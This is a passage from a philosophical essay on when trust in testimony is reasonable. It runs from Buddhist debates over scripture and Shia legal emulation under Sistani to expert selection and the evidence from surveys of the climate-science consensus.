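Buddhists also rely on scripture for claims that nobody can check, so they had reason to care about this dispute. In the early sixth century, the philosopher Dignāga recognised only two sources of knowledge, perception and inference, and treated learning from other people as a kind of inference. On one modern reading, which Picascia follows, he argued that trustworthy people are as reliable about things we cannot verify, such as heaven, as they are about things we can. Nyāya philosophers reasoned in the same way, but Dignāga's argument concerns one speaker, so the question of shared authorship does not arise.

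Dharmakīrti, the most influential interpreter of Dignāga, lived in the sixth or seventh century and rejected this inference. He said that honesty and wisdom are states of mind, and that people can fake the words and gestures that seem to reveal them. A good record isn't enough either, because people who are trustworthy in some situations go wrong in others. His objection follows from his general theory of inference. According to Gillon and Hayes (2008), in *Dharmakīrti on the role of causation in inference*, he held that two things may not always go together, even if we have seen them together many times and never seen one without the other. Smoke is a sign of fire because fire causes smoke. No such causal link ties a person's statements to the truth, so a listener can infer from the words alone only what the speaker means to convey.

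Dharmakīrti still thought scripture had a use, but a limited one, as Tillemans (1999) explains in *Scripture, Logic, Language*. People can perceive some things, such as a vase, and infer others, such as the impermanence of everything produced by causes. Other matters are "radically inaccessible" to both perception and ordinary inference, such as the heavens, or which deed in one life leads to which result in a later one. Dharmakīrti allowed appeals to scripture only on these matters. He criticised rival schools for quoting scripture on whether sound is permanent, since people can settle that by reasoning. If perception or reasoning contradicted a Buddhist text, he thought a Buddhist could reject the text without fault.

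A scripture must also pass three tests before anyone uses it on inaccessible matters:

1. Perception does not refute what it teaches about things people can see.
2. Ordinary reasoning does not refute what it teaches about things people can infer.
3. Its teachings about inaccessible things do not contradict one another.

Dharmakīrti also gives a shorter version of the argument. He thought that reasoning could establish the Buddha's main point, the four noble truths, which concern suffering, its cause, its end and the way to end it. He concluded that because the Buddha was right about these, people may rely on him about the rest.

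Here Dharmakīrti seems to take back what he said against Dignāga, since Tillemans describes this reasoning as an inductive argument from checked claims to unchecked ones. The best explanation is that he ranks the conclusion below a proper inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011) quotes his remark that scripture "has no claim to certainty". He accepts scripture anyway because a person who wants to follow a religious path has to act on something and has no other guidance on these matters. Śākyabuddhi, an eighth-century commentator, said that such people cannot do without scripture, but that objective facts do not support it. A Buddhist in this position resembles the person whom Clifford allows to act on a probability without believing it. Dharmakīrti therefore accepts that relying on scripture can be reasonable, but he rejects the strong version of the equal-footing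 claim because he denies that scripture deserves as much confidence as a well-founded inference.

Hayes doubts that people can verify the noble truths as independently as Dharmakīrti's argument requires. Dharmakīrti taught that repeated thought shapes what a person perceives. An ascetic who has practised contemplating corpses sees a corpse where a lustful man sees an attractive woman and a dog sees food. Dharmakīrti nevertheless counts the ascetic's vision as knowledge, apparently because it agrees with what he thinks reason shows about the body. Hayes concludes that for Dharmakīrti the experiences that confirm Buddhist doctrine are the ones that people already interpret in line with it. If so, believers partly decide how well experience confirms their scripture.

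### From checked claims to uncheckable ones

Suppose, though, that in a fair test a source made 20 yes-or-no claims that people could check, and all 20 were right. Someone guessing would do this about once in a million attempts, so the source evidently has a good method for questions of that kind. It now makes a yes-or-no claim that nobody can check, and the listener wants to know how likely it is to be true.

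This depends on whether the source uses the same method for both kinds of claim. If it does, suppose that it is 90 per cent reliable on the uncheckable ones. If it does not, and the listener knows nothing else about how it reached them, it does no better than a coin, which is right 50 per cent of the time. Let *s* be the probability that one method serves both. The probability that the uncheckable claim is true is then

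0.9 × *s* + 0.5 × (1 − *s*) = 0.5 + 0.4 × *s*.

| Chance of a shared method | Chance that the uncheckable claim is true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 54% |
| 80% | 82% |

The perfect score does not help the listener choose between these two rows. In both, the source has a good method for checkable questions, so 20 right answers out of 20 are equally likely whether or not the method extends further. Evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses does not change their relative probabilities. Even a score of 2,000 out of 2,000 would not change *s*. It might justify raising the 90 per cent to 99, but with a 10 per cent chance of a shared method, the uncheckable claim would still be only about 55 per cent likely.

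Few religious teachings are yes-or-no claims with even odds. If a teaching specifies one of ten equally plausible results of a deed, a source with no method for such questions would be right 10 per cent of the time. The teaching is then 18 per cent likely to be true if the chance of a shared method is 10 per cent, and 74 per cent likely if that chance is 80 per cent. The more specific the teaching, the more its likelihood depends on whether the two kinds of claim share a method.

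The Buddhist philosopher Āryadeva, who wrote before Dharmakīrti, argued that rival teachers who were wrong about things people can reason out must also be wrong about things people cannot. That goes too far, since a teacher's errors about checkable claims do not make the uncheckable ones false. But they do take away the listener's reason to think the teacher has a good method that extends to the uncheckable claims, so the teacher's record does not support those claims.

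### Clifford's spectroscope

Clifford considered the same problem for a scientific instrument. A spectroscope spreads light out by colour, and hot hydrogen in a laboratory produces bright lines in particular places. The same lines appear when astronomers point the instrument at the sun, so they conclude that the sun contains hydrogen. Clifford himself raised the objection that people have checked the spectroscope on substances they can handle, but nobody can go to the sun to check it there.

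He answers that in both cases the spectroscope registers how fast the incoming light vibrates. It is built so that if it were wrong about sunlight, it would also be wrong about light from the flame. Checking it on the flame therefore also checks how it handles sunlight. This is the separate support that *s* needs, and it comes from knowing how the instrument works, which no number of correct readings could have shown.

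Clifford admits that the conclusion also assumes that the sun is made of substances like those on Earth, each with its own rates of vibration. Assumptions of this sort have sometimes misled astronomers. In the 1860s they found green lines in the light of certain nebulae, which are clouds of gas in space, and could not match them to any known substance. Some astronomers credited the lines to a new element, "nebulium". In 1927 the physicist Ira Bowen showed that they come from oxygen that has lost two electrons, in gas far thinner than anything in a laboratory. (Jiang and colleagues later measured the same pair of lines in distant galaxies.) Astronomers had measured the light correctly but made a wrong assumption about the gas.

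Gautama uses a similar example elsewhere in the *Nyāya-sūtra*, where he says that a balance, which people use to measure things, can itself be tested. Commentators explain that someone who doubts a balance can use it to weigh a piece of gold whose weight is already known from a reliable one. If the new balance gives the right weight, it is reasonable to trust it with other gold, because both pieces press on the pan in the same way. Learning that its maker also made accurate rulers would be much weaker evidence, and sharing an author with the medical text gives the Veda about that kind of support.

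For a scripture, the equivalent of the spectroscope would be a way of knowing that demonstrably produced both the checkable and the uncheckable claims. The medical argument could supply one if the texts contained remedies that nobody could have found by trial and error. If a second-century text explained that mosquitoes carry the parasite that causes malaria, that record would be more likely under an author with superhuman knowledge than under observant healers, and so it would raise *s*. Jayanta's view that human beings wrote the medical texts counts against superhuman authorship.

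The Buddhist case is more promising in one respect, because early texts describe how the Buddha came to know what he taught. In one pattern of these accounts, which Hayes summarises, he entered deep meditation, remembered his past lives, saw with superhuman vision how beings die and are reborn according to their conduct, and finally turned his mind to the four noble truths. On this account the teaching about rebirth came from the vision. But Dharmakīrti's test concerns the noble truths, which he thinks people can establish by reasoning. Someone who confirms them has learned that the Buddha reasoned well about suffering, but has not tested the vision.

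A closer equivalent would be a test of the vision itself, like the written prediction that would support a prophet. If the Buddha had repeatedly described the deaths of strangers in distant places before any news could arrive, people would have checked the same faculty he used to see rebirth. This would not close the whole gap, because seeing rebirth also requires recognising a dead person in a new body, which nobody could check. But such reports would make a shared method far more likely than the noble truths alone do.

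Most people take the workings of a spectroscope on trust too, as a believer may object, but others have taken the instrument apart and can explain why it must treat sunlight and flame alike. Nobody has similarly examined how a prophet or a buddha knows things.

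## Following a jurist as a patient follows a doctor

Some religious authorities claim no special way of knowing things. In Twelver Shia Islam, the largest branch of Shiism, believers take religious law from scholars who have spent decades studying Arabic, scripture and legal reasoning, and who admit they can be wrong. These scholars are much more like academic experts than prophets are. The usual argument for following them is that sensible people also follow their doctors.

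Twelvers believe that twelve infallible Imams guided the community after Muhammad, and that the last of them went into hiding in the ninth century. Until he returns, believers need another way to find out what God's law requires. A *mujtahid* is a jurist qualified to work the law out from its sources. Everyone else is supposed to practise *taqlid*, or emulation, by committing to follow a particular jurist's rulings.

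The historian Roy Mottahedeh writes in *The Quandaries of Emulation* (2011) that the modern system developed around Murtada Ansari, a jurist who died in 1864. Ansari's methods made legal reasoning harder for laypeople to follow, while printed books, the telegraph and safer travel carried his rulings to believers far away. One of his pupils opened a manual of those rulings with the slogan that authority belongs to the most learned living jurist and, after his death, to the next most learned. When Mottahedeh revised his lecture in 2014, Twelvers widely recognised about six leading jurists, and most seemed to follow Ali al-Sistani, an Iranian living in Najaf, Iraq.

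### The comparison with doctors

Jurists defend emulation by pointing out that reasonable people everywhere, when they lack knowledge of a subject, consult those who have it. A sick person goes to a doctor, and a believer who cannot work out the law should likewise go to a jurist. The argument has to start outside religious law, because a believer who obeyed jurists only on a jurist's word would be reasoning in a circle.

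In his manual, *Islamic Laws*, Sistani gives believers three options. They can become jurists, follow one, or act with precaution, which means behaving in a way that would satisfy every jurist. If some jurists forbid an act and others allow it, a cautious person avoids it. If some think an act obligatory and others merely recommend it, he performs it. Mottahedeh remarks that few people choose this burdensome way of living.

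Precaution is possible because emulation mainly concerns conduct. When two jurists disagree about whether a traveller should say the full prayer or the shortened one, the traveller can say both without believing either jurist. Someone can also follow a ruling without being sure it is correct, just as a patient can take a pill that will only probably help.

The comparison works less well when the adviser is wrong. Shia jurists hold that a person who followed the right jurist is not to blame for that jurist's mistakes, and Sistani has written that only a ruling from the most learned jurist will serve as an excuse on the day of resurrection. A patient has no such protection, because the wrong drug affects his body whoever chose it. The practice of consulting doctors is thus a reason to expect better rulings from a jurist than from oneself, but not to expect God to accept the excuse, which depends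 on how God judges people.

### Beliefs a jurist cannot supply

Sistani's first ruling is that Muslims must hold the fundamentals of religion through their own insight, and may not accept them just because a knowledgeable person says so. For Twelvers, the fundamentals are the oneness of God, God's justice, prophethood, the authority of the Imams and the resurrection. He begins with the same limit in *Following a Mujtahid*, an online answer to the question of why emulation is necessary.

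Sistani is stricter than Augustine, who defended taking the Church's word about Christ by pointing out that people take their mothers' word about who their fathers are. Sistani would not let anyone accept Muhammad's prophethood on a jurist's word, so he treats jurists like other experts on questions of law but not on the fundamentals of the faith. But he still counts as a Muslim anyone who is certain of the true beliefs without having reasoned his way to them. That probably describes most believers, who learned their religion as children.

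The division of labour looks odd at first, because laypeople have to settle for themselves whether God exists and sent prophets, on which thoughtful people disagree more than on almost anything, but should defer on how many times to wash an unclean dish. A jurist could answer that anyone can follow the main arguments for God's existence, while a legal question may require comparing many reports in medieval Arabic. The legal question may well take longer to research, but philosophers who have spent their lives on the arguments for God's existence still disagree about them, so judging those arguments well must be harder than following them.

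The Sunni theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, attacked unthinking imitation in these matters. In his autobiography he recalls noticing that the children of Christians, Jews and Muslims grew up in their parents' religion. He adds that emulation lasts only until a person realises he is practising it. After that it is like broken glass, which can't be patched and has to be melted down and remade. The philosopher Helen De Cruz writes in *Religious Disagreement* that he came to think mystical experience was the only secure way to learn about God. He still wanted laypeople to consult jurists about the law, and argued that this was not blind imitation because they had good reason to do it.

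Al-Ghazali's observation about children is a serious problem for anyone who accepts the fundamentals of religion on a parent's word. If a man would have been equally sure of a different religion had he grown up in another family, his certainty is poor evidence for the one he has. Medicine varies much less with upbringing, and patients in Tehran and Rome will usually get similar treatment for the same infection.

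The Akhbaris, a Shia movement that dominated the Twelver world for much of the eighteenth century, objected to emulation in law as well. Mottahedeh explains that they thought any cleric of sound mind who had mastered Arabic could form an opinion on God's law by reading the Quran and the authenticated sayings of Muhammad and the Imams. They held that elaborate legal reasoning produced only probable opinions, and that believers owed obedience to the infallible Imams, not to fallible jurists. Their opponents, the Usulis, replied that somebody has to reason about the law because the sayings sometimes conflict, some were forged, and they don't cover every new question. The Usulis won, and today's leading jurists belong to their school. But even under the Akhbari system, a farmer who knew no Arabic would have had to trust someone else's reading.

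### How a layperson finds the most learned jurist

Sistani requires the jurist a believer follows to be a sane adult man, a Twelver, of legitimate birth, and dutiful, meaning that he does what religious law requires. His neighbours' good opinion is a sign that he is dutiful. Honesty and sanity make a jurist more reliable, but being male and of legitimate birth do not, just as neither would help a patient choose a surgeon.

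When jurists disagree about everyday matters, the believer must follow the most learned one. Sistani gives three ways of identifying him:

1. The believer is certain of it himself, for instance because he is a scholar.
2. Two learned and dutiful experts name the man, and no two others contradict them. One expert whom the believer trusts is also enough.
3. The believer becomes confident by some other rational means, such as the statements of a group of scholars.

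Sistani says that when experts disagree, one should accept the opinion of the most experienced. If nobody can tell which jurist is the most learned, the believer should follow the more cautious one, and if that does not settle it, he may usually choose between them. He can also follow different jurists on different questions, and Sistani requires this when one jurist is more learned in some parts of the law and another in others, much as a patient sees one doctor about his heart and another about his eyes.

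The American philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studied the same problem in general terms. He asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments that each expert gives;
2. the agreement of other experts;
3. appraisals of the two by other experts, including degrees and other credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
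5. their track records.

A believer can make little use of the jurists' arguments. Goldman thinks that laypeople usually cannot judge an expert's premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection and another does not. Manuals like Sistani's give few reasons for their rulings, and jurists argue with one another mostly in advanced classes and technical books.

Sistani's rules rely mostly on appraisal by other experts. Mottahedeh writes that in practice these experts are the senior clergy of seminary towns such as Qom, in Iran, and Najaf, who settle on a leading jurist by consensus, without a vote.

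How much clerics' agreement adds depends on whether they judge for themselves. Goldman's example of worthless agreement is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, much like Clifford's tribe and its medicine man. Shia clerics are more independent than that. In 2011 a visitor published remarks in which Sistani seemed to approve of mystical philosophy, and Ishaq al-Fayyad, a fellow leading jurist in Najaf, publicly called the medieval mystic Ibn Arabi a heretic. Clergy also put Sistani under great pressure to retract, and within weeks he declared that he did not support Ibn Arabi's method. The episode is evidence that clerics criticise one another, but also that pressure from colleagues may influence a jurist's public position. Many clerics share teachers, too. Sistani studied under the previous leading jurist in Najaf, Abu al-Qasim al-Khui, who Mottahedeh thinks probably chose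 him as successor.

Believers can easily learn about one possible source of bias, the money their jurists receive. Followers pay their jurist a religious tax of one-fifth of their yearly profit after expenses, and Mottahedeh thought Sistani's income from it might well reach hundreds of millions a year. The jurists redistribute money to students and lower clergy. At the time, Fayyad paid students about a third of what Sistani paid, and another jurist, Muhammad Said al-Hakim, about a fifth. So a jurist with many followers can support more of the people who form opinions about jurists. Funding can distort medical opinion too. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Knowing who funds an expert can sometimes give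 a patient reason to prefer an unpaid expert to a paid one, but it rarely helps a believer choose between jurists, because the leading ones all receive the tax.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Laypeople cannot judge an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe when she makes it, but on the day they can look up and check. Patients can likewise learn from results whether a treatment works. Believers have no such way to check a ruling that God forbids a certain kind of loan, at least during their lifetimes. They can form a view of a jurist's political judgement, though. In 2014, after the armed group Islamic State captured Mosul, Sistani called for a united defence of Iraq and tens of thousands volunteered. But a sound decision in a war is weak evidence that a jurist's rulings on loans are correct, unless the same ability produces both.

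The missing track record also weakens the appraisals. Goldman points out that once laypeople have confirmed that some experts are good, they can reasonably trust the people those experts train or recommend. A patient who relies on a diploma is therefore relying indirectly on treatments that worked. The senior clergy of Najaf, on whom a believer relies, were also approved by earlier scholars, but no outsider along that line saw a ruling about God's will turn out right.

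### Knowing a teaching and knowing that it is true

Senior clergy can still certify that a jurist is an expert in what the tradition teaches. A good jurist knows thousands of reports about Muhammad and the Imams, who passed each one on, and how earlier jurists interpreted them. If he misquotes or overlooks a report, his rivals can catch the mistake, and so can a nonreligious historian of Islam. But knowing the texts better does not show whether God commands what the tradition teaches.

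Goldman separates the main questions in a field from questions about the existing evidence and what researchers make of it. He allows that someone who knows only the evidence and the opinions is an expert in a weak sense, even if that person is largely wrong about the main questions. An astrologer, for example, may know what the classical handbooks predict for someone born under Saturn, and other astrologers may correct his mistakes about them, although Saturn has no such influence on anyone.

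Sistani's limit on emulation fits this distinction. A person who has already concluded that God revealed a law to Muhammad, and that the Imams explained it correctly, can rightly ask a jurist what it requires, much as a client asks a lawyer what the tax code requires without expecting him to show that the code is just. A jurist's help is more limited for anyone else. If someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that God revealed such a law, no jurist's word, however learned the jurist, can reasonably make him more than 10 per cent confident that God requires travellers to shorten their prayers.

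Doctors were once in a similar position. For centuries European physicians knew in detail when the medical authorities recommended bleeding a patient, but the teaching was wrong, and many patients would have done better to ignore their physicians' advice. Modern doctors deserve more trust largely because researchers have compared treated patients with untreated ones.

### Fields that nothing outside them tests

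In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains why some kinds of expertise are hard for outsiders to judge. Anyone can test an expert axe-thrower by handing him an axe and pointing to a target. Few people can judge an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash. Laypeople have no such obvious way to check particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and everyone can see that reactors produce power. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if it has no test that outsiders can apply and no link to another field that has one. Only someone who already has expertise in such a field can recognise it in others. He suggests morality and art as likely examples, and perhaps philosophy.

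Nguyen does not discuss religious law, but his account applies differently to the reading of its texts and to the claim that it comes from God. Reading the texts draws on the study of Arabic, and a merchant who hires an Arabic interpreter soon finds out whether the interpreter is any good. So outsiders have some way of judging who knows what the tradition teaches. The claim that the law comes from God looks much more like an island, since no other field depends on it in a way that would expose a mistake.

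The philosopher Michael Cholbi has argued that moral experts are useless because only people who do not need them can recognise them. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete novice. A student who finds, on reflection, that his teacher keeps giving better arguments than his own may reasonably conclude that the teacher knows more. Al-Ghazali made a similar point in the early twelfth century. He wrote that a person who learns some medicine and some law can tell from their books that Galen was a doctor and al-Shafii a jurist, and he thought people could recognise a prophet in much the same way.

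But this method works only if the person's own judgement is already fairly good. A member of the Ku Klux Klan who looks for moral advice will probably choose another racist, whose arguments he will find excellent. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. It also prevents opposing groups from agreeing on who the experts are. Sistani's rule that a jurist must be a Twelver has this effect, since a Sunni would never accept it. If a person was raised with false fundamentals, choosing carefully among the scholars of his own tradition would probably not reveal the error.

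Nguyen sees no easy solution. He considers listening to everyone equally, without first deciding who is reliable, but reports that in the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner's computer simulation, this helped only if confident people tended to be right.

Some academic fields may be nearly as isolated. Nguyen cites the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who notes that a university dean cannot judge a job candidate's work in an unfamiliar discipline and has to ask the department. Nguyen suspects that literary theory, and perhaps macroeconomics, is hard for outsiders to test. A layperson who trusts a literary theorist about which novels are great may therefore have no better grounds than a believer who trusts a jurist about God's will. The middle version of the equal-footing claim, that both kinds of trust can be reasonable for the same kind of reason, is more plausible for the jurist and the literary theorist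 than for the jurist and the doctor.

### What religious experts are for

Van Inwagen's point against Clifford, that equally able people disagree, leads some philosophers to doubt that religious experts exist. They argue that neither side of such a disagreement knows the answer, and that an expert must have knowledge. Jennifer Lackey gives two replies in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. People can be experts on the evidence and arguments even when the main question remains open. One side may also be right, and so give reliably true answers, though a layperson would still have to work out which side that is.

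Lackey thinks this last difficulty is much worse if people treat an expert as an authority whose judgement replaces their own reasons. She recommends that they treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh with everything else they know. In her example, a person with doubts about God goes to a pastor. The pastor can guide the person wisely by talking through the doubts and explaining the grounds for the church's teaching, but it would be strange for the person to conclude that God exists simply because the pastor says so. Laypeople can also tell whether an adviser explains things clearly, listens and answers questions, even when they cannot tell who is right.

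These qualities make a pastor more useful, but like the good character of Clifford's prophets, they are poor evidence that his doctrine is true. Lackey's model also fits emulation badly. A believer who looks up whether he must fast while ill usually wants a ruling, and Sistani's manual states the ruling without giving reasons.

De Cruz thinks the adviser model leaves laypeople too free. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics for sepsis, the patient should not weigh this against a herbalist's opinion and choose the herbs. The model also does not help when advisers disagree. She does not doubt that religious experts exist in a social sense, since even small societies with few other specialists have them. In Central Africa, for example, *baganga* make containers meant to summon the power of ancestors against illness or infertility, and the *baganga*'s reputation depends on whether clients think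 the containers worked.

De Cruz proposes treating experts as teachers, which is what "rabbi" and "guru" mean. A teacher's word deserves some deference, but a good student looks for the reasons behind it. She uses *taqlid* to mean accepting a teacher's word without looking for reasons. This is close to al-Ghazali's complaint and harsher than what Shia jurists mean by the term.

Her model student is Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher, who revered the rabbis of the Talmud but rejected the astrology that some of them accepted. He argued that they had spoken about the stars as educated men of their time and were not passing on prophetic teaching. He could correct them because astronomers had since learned more. The same rabbis disagreed about when the Messiah would come, but he had no comparable experts to consult on that question.

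## The scientific consensus on climate change

Someone who cannot judge a climate model can still learn that nearly all climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. That agreement is the main evidence most laypeople have. Theologians long offered the same kind of evidence when they argued that God must exist because nearly everyone believes in a god. The strength of either agreement as evidence depends on how people reached it.

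### Counting papers and asking scientists

Researchers have tested for agreement on a narrow claim, that the Earth has warmed in recent decades and that people are the main cause, chiefly by burning fossil fuels. In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes published a survey of 928 abstracts of scientific papers. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, reports that 75 per cent endorsed the claim or took it for granted, 25 per cent dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position, and none rejected it.

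In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked Earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. About 3,100 replied, and 82 per cent said yes. Among those who specialised in climate science and published mainly on it, 75 of 77 (97 per cent) said yes.

A much larger count produced the same percentage. John Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, collected 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website Cook founded to rebut climate sceptics, rated them without seeing the authors' names. The seven-point scale ran from explicitly endorsing human-caused warming, with a figure for the human share, to explicitly rejecting it with a figure. Two people rated each abstract. They initially disagreed in about a third of cases, and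 another person settled the disagreements they could not resolve.

About 66 per cent of the abstracts took no position. The other 4,014 included 3,896 (97.1 per cent) that endorsed human-caused warming, 78 that rejected it and 40 that expressed uncertainty. Cook's team also asked authors to rate their own papers, based on the full paper rather than the abstract. About 1,200 did so, only 14 per cent of those asked. By their ratings, 36 per cent of the papers took no position and 97.2 per cent of the rest endorsed human-caused warming.

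Critics objected to leaving out the two-thirds of abstracts that took no position. David Legates and colleagues counted only 41 abstracts, 0.3 per cent of the total, in which scientists explicitly stated that people had caused most of the warming. But scientists rarely restate in an abstract what their readers already accept, just as a paper on a new vaccine seldom mentions that germs cause disease. When scientists rated their own papers, they reported that many took a position even though the abstracts did not. The economist Richard Tol found inconsistencies in the abstract ratings and put the level of agreement nearer 91 per cent, but he agreed that the literature overwhelmingly supports the claim. The critics are right that in most of the endorsing abstracts, scientists stated or implied only that people contribute to the warming, which is a weaker claim than that they cause most of it.

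In one of two more recent studies, both from October 2021, Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry drew a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 climate papers published since 2012. Of the 2,718 relevant papers, four were sceptical. The team reported a consensus of more than 99 per cent by counting every paper that did not reject the claim as accepting it, a more generous rule than Cook's. Under Cook's rule the figure is still about 99.5 per cent, because there were so few sceptical papers.

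Krista Myers and colleagues answered the critics' good point by asking scientists directly whether the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. Among the 2,780 Earth scientists who replied, agreement rose with expertise. Of the 153 whose climate expertise the team had confirmed, 151 said yes, including everyone who had published at least 20 papers on climate change in the previous five years.

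None of these studies measured agreement about how much harm the warming will do or which policies are worth their cost, so quoting "97 per cent" in an argument about a carbon tax misapplies the figure.

### What one more expert adds

Suppose a layperson thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. Five experts then assert it, and each is twice as likely to do so if it is true as if it is false. The first expert's assertion moves the odds to 2 to 1. If the other four reached their views independently, each doubles the odds again, bringing them to 32 to 1. If they merely copied the first, they would have said the same thing whether or not the claim was true, so the odds stay at 2 to 1.

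Goldman, whose five sources of evidence include agreement among experts, gives a condition for when a further believer counts. Suppose that X already believes a claim and Y comes to agree. Y's agreement adds something only if

If X believes a claim, Y is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

Goldman requires only that Y would have been somewhat less likely to go along with a mistake, so Y need not work in isolation from X. The followers of his imaginary guru fail this condition, since they would accept the guru's errors as readily as his truths.

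Suppose the other four experts hear the claim from the first and check it loosely. Each would agree with it 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, and the four together roughly double them.

| How the other four formed their views | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
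|---|---|---|
| Separately | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| By a loose check of the first expert's claim | about 4 to 1 | 80% |
| By copying | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that followers who lack independence can sometimes count as evidence. One case that supports him is a follower who chose her teacher carefully. Even if she repeats everything the teacher says, her choice is some evidence that he is reliable, because she is a sensible person.

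The multiplication can also overstate the odds. Applied to the survey by Myers and colleagues, with the two dissenters subtracted, it would double the odds 149 times and give a number with 45 digits. That much certainty is unjustified because experts can share a mistake. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that, if the claim were false, a flaw in the common evidence would lead every expert to believe it anyway. Then their agreement is at most 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and no number of additional experts can push the odds past 20 to 1. Once many experts agree, a new kind of evidence can add far more than another thousand experts. A second body of evidence with its own unrelated 5 per cent chance of such a flaw would raise the limit to 400 to 1.

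### Shared data and shared training

Climate scientists use many of the same temperature records and learned from many of the same textbooks. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists agree partly because they are trained in the reigning theory, and many of his readers took this to make their agreement weaker evidence. It does, but an example in *Consensus Gentium* (Kelly, 2011) shows why their agreement still provides much evidence. Ten people work out the same hard sum, and all get 138. They had the same data and probably learned arithmetic in much the same way, but their agreement is still very good evidence that 138 is correct, because each of them could have noticed a slip that the others made.

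Climate scientists share data, but that is a problem only if the data are wrong, and the scientists have more than one kind. Thermometers on land, floats in the ocean and instruments on satellites all show warming. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed, which physicists expect if greenhouse gases are causing the warming but not if the sun is.

John Christy and Roy Spencer, two of the best-known sceptics in the field, produce one of the satellite temperature records. At first it showed almost no warming. Other scientists found that the calculations had not properly accounted for changes in the satellites' orbits. Christy and Spencer accepted the corrections, and their record now shows the lower atmosphere warming by roughly 0.15°C per decade.

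Another worry is that scientists agree because they profit from agreeing. *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson, 2025) discusses three ethicists who call majority opinion a fragile basis for authority, since money and reputation can also produce majorities. A layperson can test this worry by looking for people whose incentives favored the opposite conclusion. Between 1977 and 2003, scientists at the oil company Exxon projected future warming in internal documents and journal articles. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that these projections averaged about 0.2°C per decade, the same as those of academic and government scientists. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the temperature records and led a team that rebuilt them, partly with money from a foundation of the oil and chemicals billionaire Charles Koch. In 2012 he announced that the warming was real and that people had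 caused almost all of it.

These cases meet Goldman's condition well. If the claim had been false, Exxon's scientists and Muller would have had strong reasons to find that out and publish it.

### Five sceptics and the National Academies

Anderson thinks that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whom to believe about a scientific question. She proposes that laypeople look at four things:

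1. Competence. She ranks sources on a scale that runs from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and the leaders of the field itself.
2. Honesty. Signs against it include conflicts of interest, cherry-picked data and quotations out of context.
3. Responsiveness to evidence. Signs against it include avoiding peer review, going to the press or politicians before making one's case to experts, and repeating a claim after others have refuted it without answering them.
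4. Agreement among the experts who pass these tests.

The third needs little technical knowledge. In her example, a man claims that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the man has not answered the evidence. If he had objected that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong but would have been taking part in the discussion.

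Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus, and then to accept it despite a handful of dissenters. She applied her criteria to the climate debate of 2011, in which, she argued, the dissenters talked to the press but seldom published in scientific journals. A harder case arose in July 2025, when the US Department of Energy published a report by Christy, Spencer, the climatologist Judith Curry, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick, all of whom had publicly questioned mainstream conclusions. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that climate models overestimate warming, that scientists cannot so easily separate human effects from natural variation, and that the warming would probably do less economic damage than commonly believed.

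The competence test does not rule these authors out. Christy, Spencer and Curry have long records of climate research, so they rank high on Anderson's scale. Koonin and McKitrick rank lower, though McKitrick has published on the statistics of temperature records.

The evidence on honesty is mixed. Koonin had been chief scientist at the oil company BP, which is a reason to treat his claims with care but doesn't refute them. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather made a more specific complaint. He and his colleagues had compared 17 old model projections with later temperatures and found that 14 were consistent with them, after adjusting for differences between assumed and actual emissions. Hausfather objected that Koonin and his four co-authors had used a figure from that paper's supplementary material to cast doubt on models and had left out its main finding. A layperson can check this against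 the paper's abstract. Anderson's idea of honesty covers such cases, because she thinks an honest expert also avoids misleading people by being selective.

The five did worse than their critics on responsiveness. They drafted the report in about two months, and the department released it the day the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Department staff reviewed it beforehand, but no outside experts did. The department then invited public comments. More than 85 scientists, led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, sent a reply of over 400 pages, and within days Chris Wright, the energy secretary, dissolved the group. Anderson's test of whether someone answers criticism applies only after a dialogue, so it cannot show how the five would have replied. It does count against the department, which asked for criticism and then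 disbanded the group that was supposed to answer it.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published their own review in September 2025. Their committee worked even faster than the five authors, taking about six weeks, but outside experts reviewed its report before publication. The committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute". Anderson recommends National Academies reports, among other sources, for finding out whether experts agree.

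Wright chose all five authors, and he chose people with similar views. Their agreement is therefore almost no evidence for those views, since they would have agreed whether or not the views were true. A committee picked by the National Academies may face the same suspicion, but its conclusions match those of scientific bodies in many countries, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments with opposing interests in oil jointly oversee.

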